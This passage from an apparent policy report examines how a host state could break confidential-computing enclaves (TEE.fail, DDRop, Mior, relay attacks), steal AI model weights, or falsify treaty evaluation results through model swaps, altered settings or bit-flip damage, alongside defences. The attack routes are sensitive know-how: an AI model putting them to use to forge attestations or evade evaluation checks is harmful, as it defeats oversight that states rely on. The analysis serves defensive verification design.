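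De Meulemeester and colleagues have published the board's design, its firmware and the attack code, so a host state could build on their work. They list data-centre staff, supply-chain tampering and legal compulsion as ways for an attacker to reach a server. A host state that runs its own data centre needs none of these. If a private company runs it, the state could order the company to admit state technicians. Hiring a commercial cloud provider on the host's territory therefore does little to rule out physical attacks.

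### Mior and other software attacks on AMD

Mior, which researchers at ETH Zurich made public in November 2026, gives a host similar powers on AMD servers without an interposer. The project's own page, XCA's *Mior* (2026), describes the attack as software-only, but The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that the host must control a device such as a graphics card, as well as the hypervisor and the BIOS. An AI server normally contains graphics cards, so one more would not look out of place, and the host would spend little on anything but expertise.

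The attack interferes with the server's start-up so that part of the Reverse Map Table stays blank, even though start-up finishes without errors. The hypervisor can then rewrite the table's protections. The team used this to read and change a protected virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, the team gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one, and AMD's security processor signed reports describing the harmless one. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. The team tested one AMD Zen 5 processor and considers the two previous generations potentially affected.

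AMD can fix Mior with an update, but it cannot fix deterministic encryption that way. AMD lists new security firmware dated August 12 and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. An evaluation on AMD hardware would have to wait until the host's server maker had released the update and the host had installed it.

The developer needs a way to tell from a distance that the host has installed the update. AMD builds this into the attestation key, which depends on the firmware version. The chip starts from a root secret and derives a chain of secrets, one for each version:

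s_(v−1) = H(s_v)

Here s_v is the secret for version v, and H is a hash function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Firmware that has one version's secret can compute the secrets of older versions but not newer ones. Outdated firmware therefore can't sign as if it were up to date, provided AMD gives each fix a higher version number.

This protection depends on keeping the root secret hidden, since anyone who has it can compute the whole chain. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge valid reports for any firmware version. AMD replied that its internal expert did not believe any action was necessary, because the attack relied on a vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. A developer can avoid the problem by refusing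 to release the key to a Milan processor.

Newer AMD processors have had other flaws. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) gained full access to the memory of a fully attested virtual machine on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. The attack needs only control of the hypervisor and, according to the researchers, always succeeds. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) had already used another flaw to read and write protected memory and forge attestation reports. Mior is unrelated to that flaw and to AMD's fix for it. A team from ETH Zurich and Google published Skyfall in the same week as Mior. Skyfall leaks data from protected virtual machines, and the team used it to recover a disk-encryption key.

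AMD can patch these flaws one at a time, but new ones have kept appearing, and a state may know of unpublished ones. An up-to-date version number shows the developer only that AMD has dealt with the flaws it knows about.

### What the attacks leave visible

None of the three main attacks has to leave a trace in the attestation itself. Any evidence would be at the server.

| Attack | What a distant party sees | What someone at the server might find |
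|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | A valid report at Intel's highest trust level | An interposer and slower memory during the key theft, possibly nothing afterwards |
| DDRop | A valid report naming approved software | A small board at a memory module, with memory running at normal speed |
| Mior | A valid report naming approved software | A modified BIOS and a graphics card that may look ordinary |

The developer state might therefore want its own inspectors in the room. They could look for interposers before the developer releases the key and stay until the test ends. This would help against DDRop and the memory-reading part of Mior, because both require the host to attack the machine running the enclave.

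Inspection is much less effective against a stolen key. A host could buy the same model of Intel server, extract its attestation key in a government laboratory and remove the equipment months before the evaluation. The inspectors would find nothing suspicious in the test room. The host would use the stolen key on a second machine that the inspectors never saw, and would only have to redirect the developer's connection to it.

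### Diverting the connection

An attestation shows what code is running but not where. Two enclaves running the same software on different machines have identical measurements, and a host that controls the network can direct the developer to either one, which researchers call a diversion attack. In a relay attack, the host sits between the developer and a genuine enclave and presents the enclave's attestation as its own.

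Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden studied relay attacks on attested TLS, which combines attestation with the encryption that protects ordinary web connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that they tested seven methods of tying the attestation to the connection and none prevented the attacks. The flaw received a high severity rating and affected working systems, including the one Meta uses to process WhatsApp messages privately.

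Sakurai is less pessimistic. The better constructions include the server's certificate in the attestation, and a relay attack on them succeeds only if a private key has leaked from the enclave or the components that protect it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes tying the attestation to data specific to the current connection, so that stealing a reusable credential is not enough for a relay attack. Engineers at the internet standards body IETF are also using formal verification, which checks a design mathematically, in their work on a standard.

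The key release step in an evaluation already includes a similar protection, because the developer encrypts the key to the weights with the attested enclave's public key. This protection depends on Sakurai's condition. A host that has physically attacked an enclave can take the matching private key from the enclave's memory, and a host with a stolen attestation key can fake an enclave using its own key pair.

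Sakurai concludes that diversion is a threat only when it leads to a machine that the attacker can physically reach. A cloud customer can hope that no such machine is involved, but a rival state acting as host can physically reach every machine on its territory.

### What the vendors promise and the researchers advise

Intel and AMD both exclude physical attacks from the threats their enclaves are meant to stop. After the TEE.fail attack, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) said the research did not change the company's earlier statement that such attacks were out of scope. But AMD accepted Staleus, a software attack, as in scope and issued an advisory.

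Excluding physical attacks makes sense when cloud companies guard the hardware, but not when a rival state hosts the test. If the host succeeds with an interposer, neither company has broken a promise. A treaty that requires only "a certified enclave" would therefore not cover the host's most obvious attack.

A quick fix is unlikely. Intel has indicated that updating the processor's microcode (its built-in low-level instructions) can't change the memory encryption, so current chips will stay vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues say that combining large amounts of encrypted memory with the older protections needs more research, and Sakurai considers waiting for robust hardware fixes unrealistic as of 2026. Software inside the enclave can hide some of the patterns that deterministic encryption reveals, but according to TEE.fail this will probably be expensive.

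They also advise users to check where the machine is. Users can require proof that it is in a secure data centre, or list individual processors known to be in secure places and send secrets only to those. Several blockchain projects have begun to do this.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor is one way to build such a list. Every processor has a unique, unchangeable identifier. The organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate for that identifier, and the distant party compares the certificate with the identifier in the attestation. In the prototype, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The check works even if an attacker uses a key stolen from another machine, because the chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to the processor it came from. Intel now ships a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, and AMD offers one to cloud providers.

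All three schemes show which organisation owns or manages the machine, which helps only if that organisation is trustworthy. TEE Anchor explicitly does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's machines. If China hosted a test of an American model, a certificate showing that the server belonged to the Chinese government would not reassure the developer.

The developer state could adapt the idea by signing the certificates itself. It would choose the processors, inspect the servers and release the key only to machines on its list. The host could not then divert the connection to an unlisted machine or use a key taken from one. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, already does something similar for participants that distrust each other. Its members keep a shared register of processors and their locations, and they add a machine by majority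 vote after receiving evidence such as a physical visit.

A list of approved processors does not protect the listed machines. If the host had a processor before the developer inspected it, the host may already have that processor's key. The developer would therefore want to supply the processors, or at least reset their attestation secrets where the chip allows it. It would also need people or seals to protect the servers between the inspection and the end of the test, since an interposer takes only minutes to install.

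### One break for two purposes

A forged attestation can be used both to steal weights and to falsify results, so measures that make forgery harder protect both the developer state and the relying state. A designer can adopt them without deciding which threat matters more.

To steal the weights, the host needs the developer to accept a false attestation only once, when the key is released, but a false result has to go undetected for as long as other states rely on it. If investigators found an interposer a week after the test, the two sides could cancel the score and repeat the evaluation, but the developer could not undo the theft of the weights.

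## Copying the weights: what it takes, what it leaves behind and what prevents it

A host state that has broken the enclave still has to obtain a model it can run. It can get the key that decrypts the weights file, or read the weights from memory while the enclave is using them. The key is usually easier to get, because the host already has everything else it needs.

### A terabyte or 32 bytes

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A link that carries 100 gigabits per second can move that much in 80 seconds:

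10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80 seconds

The table gives times for other models and for a slower link. It assumes one byte per parameter, except for the Cambridge prototype's compressed model, which used half a byte.

| What the host moves | Size | At 100 gigabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, compressed | 4 GB | 0.3 seconds | 32 seconds |
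| GLM-5.1 (744 billion parameters) | 744 GB | 1 minute | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| A trillion-parameter model | 1 TB | 80 seconds | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| GLM-5.5 (about 3 trillion) | 3 TB | 4 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| The decryption key | 32 bytes | Instant | Instant |

The developer usually sends the host the encrypted weights before the test, so the host doesn't have to move them to steal them. It can keep copies of the file wherever it likes and lacks only the key, which is 32 bytes long for the widely used cipher AES-256. A technician could write the key on a slip of paper as 64 hexadecimal characters. Monitoring the data centre's outgoing traffic would catch a terabyte of data much more easily than a key.

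The key also passes through the main processor, the part of the server that researchers have broken most often. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes sending model decryption keys to the confidential virtual machine on that processor once attestation succeeds. TEE.fail and DDRop both attack the processor's memory. A host that has forged the attestation receives the key without searching the memory. The GPU's protections don't prevent the host from getting the key through a memory attack or a forged attestation.

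With the key, the host can decrypt the file on any computer. The host also has the software to run the model, because both sides read the source code of the evaluation program before the test. To check that the copy works, the host can give it the test questions and compare its score with the official one.

The developer can make the key less useful to a thief by keeping the encrypted file out of the host's hands. It could bring the file on its own drives, connect them under guard and take them away afterwards. A thief would then need both the key and a terabyte of data, so a slow outgoing link would become an obstacle. This fails if the host has rigged the server to record the file as it loads. The developer should also encrypt the weights under a new key for each evaluation, so that a key stolen from one test doesn't open the file from another.

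A host that fails once can try again at the next evaluation, and it needs to succeed only once to have a lasting copy. If each attempt has an independent probability p of success, the chance of at least one theft in n evaluations is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the host has a 2 percent chance of stealing a model's weights in each evaluation, it has a 33 percent chance of stealing at least one model's weights over 20 evaluations. A developer that would accept the risk of a single test may not accept a treaty that requires a test for every major release.

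### Where the weights lie unencrypted

A host that can't get the key can look for the weights after the enclave has decrypted them. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that a GPU can only compute on code and data that are unencrypted in its own memory. On an AI server, most of that memory is HBM (high-bandwidth memory), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU.

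The virtual machine decrypts the weights file in main memory, where the processor's own encryption hides the contents from the host. It then encrypts the weights again and sends them over the link to the GPU, which decrypts and stores them in HBM.

The encryption on that link is stronger than the encryption of main memory. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes a scheme in which an extra input changes with every message, so the same data looks different each time it is encrypted. A tag on each message reveals any alteration, and each side counts messages so it can reject old ones. A host that listens on this link can't use the repeated patterns that made TEE.fail possible.

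Links between GPUs are encrypted less consistently. Hopper, the NVIDIA generation that includes the H100 and H200, has a mode that puts eight GPUs in one enclave but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted. Pour Demain's large test used eight H200s. Traffic between GPUs during a run normally consists of intermediate results, so intercepting it would not directly reveal the weights. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts these links too. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, an operator confirms that this encryption works on eight B200s.

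### Whether NVIDIA encrypts the GPU's own memory

Researchers agree that the H100 leaves its HBM unencrypted. NVIDIA considered memory inside the package safe from common tools such as interposers, which need accessible wires. There is disagreement about Blackwell. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that Blackwell's B100 introduced HBM encryption, but they could not test it because no cloud provider offered a B100 with its enclave features turned on. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, write that both generations store the weights unencrypted and only restrict who may read them.

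NVIDIA's own documents support Jain and colleagues:

- Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, which NVIDIA updated for Blackwell in August 2025, covers the encryption of everything that enters or leaves the GPU and of the links between Blackwell GPUs. It does not mention encrypting HBM.
- In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) states that the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell, a server card whose memory sits outside the GPU package, encrypts its traffic with that memory. The entry for the B200 in the same notes contains no such statement.
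- NVIDIA attributes the slowdown from Blackwell's enclave mode to two causes, the extra time to submit work securely and the slower link from the main processor. Encrypting HBM would probably have added a third.

In NVIDIA's tests on the B300, a later Blackwell chip, enclave mode reduced the output of a 397-billion-parameter model by 1 to 7.5 percent. Such a small reduction is also easier to explain if the GPU reads its weights without decrypting them. Jain and colleagues think encrypting HBM would slow every memory access prohibitively.

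None of these documents states outright that the B200's HBM is unencrypted. That is an inference, but a designer should assume it is correct. Other descriptions use the word "protected", which does not necessarily mean encrypted, because NVIDIA can also protect memory by blocking access to it. For example, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) counts weights in GPU memory as protected without mentioning encryption of that memory.

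The same ambiguity affects Rubin, NVIDIA's latest generation. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that a Rubin rack "protects GPU execution, memory, and register states" across 72 GPUs. NVIDIA's technical description of the chip says that each GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of HBM4 memory and that its enclave features secure data at rest, in transit and in use. Neither document says that the GPU encrypts data in HBM4, which would require encryption at up to 22 terabytes per second. A developer state should get a written answer from NVIDIA before relying on that encryption.

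| Where the weights are | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Encrypted with the developer's key | Encrypted with the developer's key |
| Main memory | Encrypted, but with repeating patterns | Encrypted, but with repeating patterns |
| Link to the GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU memory | Plain | Almost certainly plain |

Rubin could remove the size limit that has kept models of several terabytes out of existing enclaves, since a full rack has about 20 terabytes of GPU memory. It would also put far more hardware in the host's possession, and the developer would have to inspect and guard all of it.

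### How hard it is to read GPU memory

To read HBM directly, a host would have to open the GPU's package and attach probes while the chip was running with the weights loaded. Gu and colleagues describe such an attack as technically challenging and likely to damage the chip permanently. NVIDIA says its enclaves aren't meant to stop this or other "sophisticated physical attacks". A state with its own chip laboratories could practise on GPUs it had bought, so the difficulty only reduces the risk.

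Encrypting HBM would help against probes, but much less against a host that had taken over the confidential virtual machine, which has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. The attacker could request the weights from the GPU, which would decrypt them as it does for any legitimate program. The main processor is therefore a more urgent problem for the developer than unencrypted HBM.

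Outsiders also have few ways to check NVIDIA's access controls. NVIDIA has published the source code of some drivers, but most of the relevant parts are inside the GPU or available only as compiled programs. Gu and colleagues had to infer how the parts worked by intercepting messages between them and comparing the results with patents. They found conflicting accounts, in a talk and in NVIDIA's patents, of which component produces the GPU's attestation. A company may accept this because it trusts NVIDIA, but China would have less reason to if its model were being tested in the United States.

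*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) has already extracted a language model's weights and other programs' cryptographic keys from GPU memory, though on less protected hardware. It used Rowhammer, an attack in which a program accesses rows of memory so rapidly that electrical charge leaks from a neighbouring row and flips bits there. The attacking program aimed the flips at the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data is in memory. By changing an entry in its own page table, it could then rewrite the table and so read or change anything in the GPU's memory.

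The experiment differs from an evaluation in several ways. Lin and colleagues attacked an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with a different type of memory (GDDR6). They assumed its error correction, which repairs some flipped bits, was off. Their program ran on the same GPU as the victim's, without an enclave. In an evaluation, the enclave would have the GPUs to itself, and the host would need to hide the attack inside the agreed test code.

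When Lin and colleagues wrote *GPUBreach*, nobody had demonstrated Rowhammer on the HBM in server GPUs, but they note that an NVIDIA security notice suggests several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell, may be affected. *GPUBreach* is good evidence that access controls on GPU memory can fail when that memory holds unencrypted data, but weak evidence that a host could use the same method on a B200 today.

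### What a theft leaves behind

Copying weights doesn't change the model's answers, so the score is still correct. Its signature is genuine, and a re-run check, which repeats part of the evaluation on other hardware, gives matching outputs. If the host obtained the key with a forged attestation, the developer's records show an ordinary key release to an approved machine.

The physical evidence depends on how the host copied the weights. An inspector might find an interposer beside a memory module, or marks where someone had opened the server. Probing HBM would probably ruin the GPU. Each NVIDIA GPU has a unique identity key, so the developer could record which GPUs it approved and check afterwards that the same ones were present and intact. But if the host stole an attestation key in a laboratory months earlier and diverted the connection, the approved server would show no sign of tampering.

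Guards may see something that an inspection after the test would miss, such as a technician opening a cabinet. Intelligence agencies may learn of a theft from an informant or from intercepted messages. Neither is dependable, and a government may be unwilling to reveal a secret source in a treaty dispute. By the time the evidence is usable, the host may have had the model for months.

### How reliable resemblance tests are

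The theft could still be discovered, but only if the host later releases a model that resembles the stolen one. Investigators who have both sets of weights can compare them directly. Training starts from random numbers, so separately trained models should not have nearly identical weights, and a close match would be strong evidence of copying.

A thief can make a stolen model harder to match to the original. It can reorder the units inside a layer and adjust the next layer accordingly, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. It can also train the model further, which shifts the weights. An examiner can look for patterns that survive these changes, but needs access to the suspected model's weights, which a state that had stolen the model would be unlikely to provide.

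If investigators can only ask the suspected model questions, the developer needs to have planted something recognisable in the original. It might have trained the model to give an odd answer to a secret prompt, or to leave a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its text. Chrapek and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2025 and concluded that they do not provide exhaustive or measurable security. The methods detect theft only after it has happened, often require expensive retraining and can make the model less accurate. Further training may also weaken the planted behaviour.

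Marking only the copy sent to the host would make a leak easier to trace. But the marked copy would have a different hash from the model in use, so relying states could no longer confirm that the two were the same by comparing hashes.

A strong match between weights, or a correct answer to a secret prompt, could support an accusation of theft. A general similarity in style or ability is weaker evidence, because a model distilled from the original's answers would also resemble it. Finding no match would not clear the host. If the host's intelligence services used the stolen model only on their own networks, investigators would have nothing to test.

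Resemblance tests are therefore most useful against a company that wants to sell a copied model. They are of little use against a state that wants four extra months of cyberattack capability and has no reason to publish anything, so the developer has to put most of its effort into preventing the theft.

### Controlling where the key goes

If the developer releases the key only to machines it has inspected and listed, the list should cover GPUs as well as main processors. The list doesn't protect those machines from attack. It also can't prove that the weights are going to the listed GPUs, because a compromised main processor can present a genuine report from a GPU it isn't using, as TEE.fail showed.

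Splitting the key protects it at the developer's end. The developer generates a random string A of the same length as the key K and computes a second string B:

B = K ⊕ A

Here ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit, giving 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. Anyone with both strings can recover K as A ⊕ B, but either string alone reveals nothing about K. The developer could give A to the company and B to a government agency, and each would send its share only after checking the attestation for itself. A single corrupt employee or hacked key service could then no longer release the weights.

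Both shares still have to be combined inside the enclave, because the model can't run until the enclave has decrypted it. A host that has broken the enclave therefore gets the whole key. Encrypting each part of the model under a separate key doesn't solve this, since the model needs all its parts to answer even one question. Splitting the key works best if the two key holders use different checks. One might verify the attestation while the other waits for inspectors in the room to confirm that the server is intact.

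### Guarding the machine

An enclosure that erases keys when someone opens it would address the physical attacks more directly. Banks already protect payment keys this way, in small sealed devices whose sensors detect drilling or a change in the casing. The developer could build a larger version around the evaluation server and deliver it sealed. To copy the weights physically, the host would have to get past the sensors without triggering them.

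Heat makes an AI server difficult to enclose securely. In NVIDIA's B300 tests, the power limit for each GPU was 1,100 watts, so eight GPUs could give off almost nine kilowatts of heat. The enclosure has to let in enough air or coolant to remove that heat without leaving an opening for a probe. It also needs a battery so that the sensors keep working if the host cuts the power.

An enclosure for current GPUs has to overwrite the GPU memory as well as the keys, because HBM holds the weights unencrypted. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the keys that protect the virtual machine and the GPU disappear when the virtual machine shuts down or the GPU resets. But memory chips can hold data for a short time after losing power, and for longer when they are cold. The enclosure therefore has to finish overwriting both before an intruder can reach the chips.

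The host also has reasons to object to a sealed box. It can't see whether the developer has hidden surveillance equipment inside, and it may not want a foreign machine with a battery and an unexplained radio signal in its data centre. The two states could inspect the parts together, choose some at random for destructive examination and seal the rest. This would show the host what was in the enclosure, but also teach its engineers how the sensors work.

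Guards from both sides can protect the server without a new kind of enclosure. They would need to watch it continuously from the joint inspection until it had erased the weights, and never leave either side's staff alone with it. This is easier for a single evaluation than for a commercial service, which might hold the same weights for a year. The guards could also disconnect unneeded network links, search people for storage devices and take custody of the developer's drives.

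People in the room can't see what the software is doing. Mior, for example, uses a modified BIOS that looks the same from outside, so the developer would need to check or supply the server's firmware before the guards started. Guards can also be careless, and either side can bribe or threaten them. Guards are most useful with a list of approved machines, because the host then has to attack a server that they are watching.

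### Scrambling the weights in memory

Other defences are meant to make the data in GPU memory useless to a host that manages to read it. CloakLM, built by Jain and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, scrambles the locations of a model's weights in memory. AI software normally stores weights in large, continuous blocks in a predictable order, so a raw copy of the memory reveals much of the model's structure.

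CloakLM loads the model's layers in a changed order and scatters the pieces across the GPU's memory. It can move them again during a run. The program keeps using the same addresses, and the GPU looks up where the data is now. CloakLM also fills the link between the main processor and the GPU with harmless traffic, which leaves less bandwidth for an intruder copying memory over it.

Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on L40S GPUs with Llama and Qwen models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. For Llama 3.1, it reduced the share of address ranges in continuous physical memory from 91 percent to about 2 percent. To test whether this stopped a thief, they copied the GPU's memory and tried to put the pieces back in order, checking the result against a known correct answer. They could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but not even 64 megabytes in the same time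 with it.

The extra traffic increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. It also added about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte to the model's loading time. Scattering the weights took about 1.5 seconds per GPU and had no measurable effect on the speed of individual steps afterwards.

These results are encouraging against an intruder with limited access and little time. Jain and colleagues aim only to make theft harder, and they assume that the computer's operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy, but in an evaluation on a rival's territory, the host controls the hypervisor. The developer could still run CloakLM inside the confidential virtual machine, but a host that took over that machine could read where the pieces were.

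A full copy of GPU memory may also be enough to undo the scattering. Lin and colleagues explain that NVIDIA GPUs keep their page tables in GPU memory, so a complete copy would probably contain the record of where each piece went. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can read this record can defeat the system. They consider the system successful if rebuilding the model costs more than training an equivalent one, but their experiment allowed only eight hours. A state would have months, and would already know the agreed software that loaded the model.

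### Partial shielding

Partial shielding keeps a small secret inside an enclave on the main processor and sends most of the computation to an untrusted GPU. Before delivery, the developer rearranges the weights with a secret permutation, so the GPU never holds them in their usable order. This could help when the GPU has no enclave features, or has ones the developer distrusts.

A system called TransLinkGuard shows how the enclave and the GPU cooperate. Let a be the data going into a layer and W the layer's true weights. The GPU holds ρᵀW, a version of the weights that the permutation ρ has rearranged. The enclave adds random noise m to the data, rearranges the sum to match and sends it to the GPU, which computes:

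(a + m)ρ · ρᵀW = aW + mW

The two permutations cancel. The enclave then subtracts mW to get aW, the correct answer. The GPU receives neither the original data nor the permutation.

The difficulty is that calculating mW for fresh noise takes the enclave about as much work as the GPU has just done. To save time, designers calculate a small set of noise vectors m₁ to m_K in advance, together with their effects m₁W to m_KW. For each new input, the enclave mixes them with random coefficients:

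m = α₁m₁ + α₂m₂ + ... + α_Km_K

The noise looks random, but it always comes from the same K vectors. After watching enough inputs, an attacker can use algebra to work out the space those vectors span and separate the noise from the data. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, used this method to recover the secret permutation and then the weights. They recovered one layer's secrets from a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters in about six minutes, and showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion.

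Saini and colleagues assumed a perfect enclave, so better hardware would not have stopped their attack. Fresh noise for every input would remove the flaw, but the enclave would then have to do the heavy calculation that the designers had moved to the GPU. Older versions of partial shielding, which run only the most sensitive layers inside the enclave, leave the rest of the model exposed. A developer state should not rely on either type to protect a leading model.

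### Computing on encrypted weights

Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to decrypt the weights on the host's machine. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers, and decrypting the result gives the same answer as doing the arithmetic on the original numbers. The developer would send encrypted weights and keep the key at home, so a host that copied everything in memory would get only ciphertext.

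Homomorphic encryption requires far too much computation and storage for testing a leading model. Chrapek and colleagues reported in 2025 that it can make both the computation and the data up to 10,000 times larger. Even small image-recognition models took minutes to run. With a 10,000-fold increase, a test that normally takes an hour would run for almost 14 months, and a terabyte of weights would grow to 10 petabytes. By comparison, the same paper found that enclave mode on an H100 reduced output by 4 to 8 percent.

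Secure multiparty computation is a related method in which several parties each hold a share of the data and calculate the answer together without revealing their shares. Chrapek and colleagues say it has similar practical problems. Both sides' machines would also have to exchange data throughout the test.

Homomorphic encryption doesn't guarantee an honest result either. The host could run the wrong calculation on the encrypted weights, and the developer, the only party that can decrypt the answers, could misreport them. The two states would need a separate way to check the score.

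### Keeping the weights at home

The developer state can avoid this problem by hosting the test itself instead of sending the weights abroad, as in the Virginia example. Spies could still try to steal the model, as they could without an evaluation, but the test would not give a rival any new access to the weights.

This protects the weights better than anything the developer could do on the host's territory, and it works with current hardware. The foreign state would then need a way to tell whether the score was false.

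## Producing a false pass or a false fail

The host state can falsify a result without getting anything out of the enclave. It can change what goes in, disturb the run, alter the report or stop the report from arriving. The table follows the order of an evaluation.

| Point | What the host needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| The model loaded | Control over what the enclave loads, and another model to load | All the answers, or a share of them |
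| The settings | Control over the agreed program or its configuration | How long, carefully or randomly the model answers |
| The questions | Access to the question file | What the test measures |
| The computation | A way to disturb memory or a processor during the run | Some or all of the answers, unpredictably |
| The scoring | Access to the marks or the program that gives them | Individual marks, or the total |
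| The signed report | A forged attestation | Anything in the report |
| Delivery | Control of the power or the network | Whether anyone receives a result |

An enclave that works as intended blocks all of these except the last. Schnabl and colleagues exclude denial of service from the attacks they consider, so their design doesn't guarantee that a report will arrive.

The settings are easy to overlook because changing them leaves the model intact. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit for customers who suspect that an online service has swapped the model they pay for. Its measure of substitution was 0.53 when the service ran a different model, but only 0.04 when it ran the right model at a slightly different temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. Customers want an audit that ignores honest adjustments, but in a treaty test a host could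 lower a genuine model's score by changing its settings, and an audit of this kind might miss it.

The scoring rules can matter just as much. In the Cambridge prototype, the scoring program couldn't read some of the model's answers to the general-knowledge test. Excluding them rather than counting them as wrong raised the score by six points to 57.4 percent. A host that could switch between these rules could change the score by the same amount without touching the model.

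Russia's anti-doping laboratories are a precedent for a host corrupting tests on its own territory. The Court of Arbitration for Sport's *World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) v. Russian Anti-Doping Agency (RUSADA)* (2020) summarises the findings of Richard McLaren, whom WADA appointed to investigate. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the people running the doping scheme passed athletes' sample bottles through a hole in the laboratory wall at night and swapped the urine for clean samples. A host could do the equivalent in an AI evaluation by loading a different model. In Moscow, the laboratory screened each sample, and if it looked positive, a deputy sports minister could order staff to "save" the athlete. Staff then stopped the analysis and reported the sample as negative, much as a host might sign a false score.

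### What damage can achieve

The host can lower a model's score by damaging the model, even without knowing the questions or the answers. Whether a lower score means a pass or a fail depends on the test.

| What the test measures | The model passes if | Damage tends to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Competence, such as reading medical scans | It scores above the limit | A false fail |
| Dangerous capability, such as helping to build a weapon | It scores below the limit | A false pass |
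| Refusal of harmful requests | It refuses often enough | Either |

Refusal tests are less predictable because a broken model may stop refusing or may produce nonsense, which a scorer could count as harmless. *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) reports that, after single-bit faults, language models gave harmful answers that their safeguards should have blocked.

Rival states are most likely to want tests for dangerous capability. On those tests, damage helps a host that wants a false pass, and that host is usually the developer's own state. A rival host normally wants a false fail, so it has to make the model look more dangerous than it is.

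Random damage will rarely raise a model's score, since it doesn't teach the model to design a pathogen. The rival host has to supply better answers from somewhere else or forge the report. If the host wrote the questions, it may already have the correct answers. Otherwise it needs experts or a stronger model. One exception is a model that scores low because it refuses to answer. Damage that weakens its refusals could raise its score, but this would expose an ability the model already had.

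*TFL* (2026) reviews research on flipping bits in language models and notes that most existing attacks make a model worse in general without controlling its output. It proposes a more targeted attack, so the difference in difficulty between lowering and raising a score may shrink.

### GPUHammer and the effect of one bit

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that flipping a single bit can ruin a model. They used Rowhammer on an RTX A6000, the same workstation GPU as in *GPUBreach*, again with error correction off. They found eight bits they could flip and tried four of them on five image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet50, DenseNet161 and InceptionV3. In the worst case, one flip reduced ResNet50's accuracy from about 80 percent to 0.02 percent.

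The damage depends on which part of a number the flip hits. The classifiers stored each weight w as a 16-bit floating-point number, which normally has the form:

w = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f)

Here e is a five-bit exponent and f is a fraction. Changing the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 adds 16 to e, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Two of the four flips changed this bit, and each reduced the accuracy of all five classifiers to 0.12 percent or less. The other two changed the fraction and affected accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

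The team didn't need to choose a particular weight. They moved each model to random positions in memory so that the flip landed on different weights, and kept the worst result from 50 attempts. For one of the flips, eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 percent of the classifiers' accuracy on average.

Language models can be just as fragile if the attacker picks the right bit. *SBFA* (2025) reports that one flip pushed Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma models below random guessing on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. An attacker may be able to choose the bit in advance if the model under test builds on a public one. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (2026) selected bits in public language models, then flipped the same bits in image-and-text models built on them. Accuracy fell by at least half in the configurations it tested. Keeping the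 weights secret therefore gives some protection against targeted damage as well as theft.

Random bit flips are less likely to break a model whose weights are 8-bit integers, which have no exponent. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of a small language model's weights at random, and the model collapsed in only 26 of 500 trials. If a model collapsed during an evaluation and the host blamed a stray memory error, relying states would have reason to doubt that explanation.

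Researchers have not yet shown that Rowhammer works on the data-centre memory used for leading models. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips on an A100, whose HBM2e memory is an earlier generation of the memory in the H100 and B200.

Later work has made the attack much stronger, but only on workstation cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced up to 23,500 times as many bit flips as *GPUHammer* and defeated error correction on the A6000. It produced none on an A30, a data-centre card with HBM2 memory, or on several newer workstation cards. These cards may have better defences or need a more sophisticated attack. A designer can conclude that a very small fault can ruin a score, but not that a host can cause one this way on an H100 or B200.

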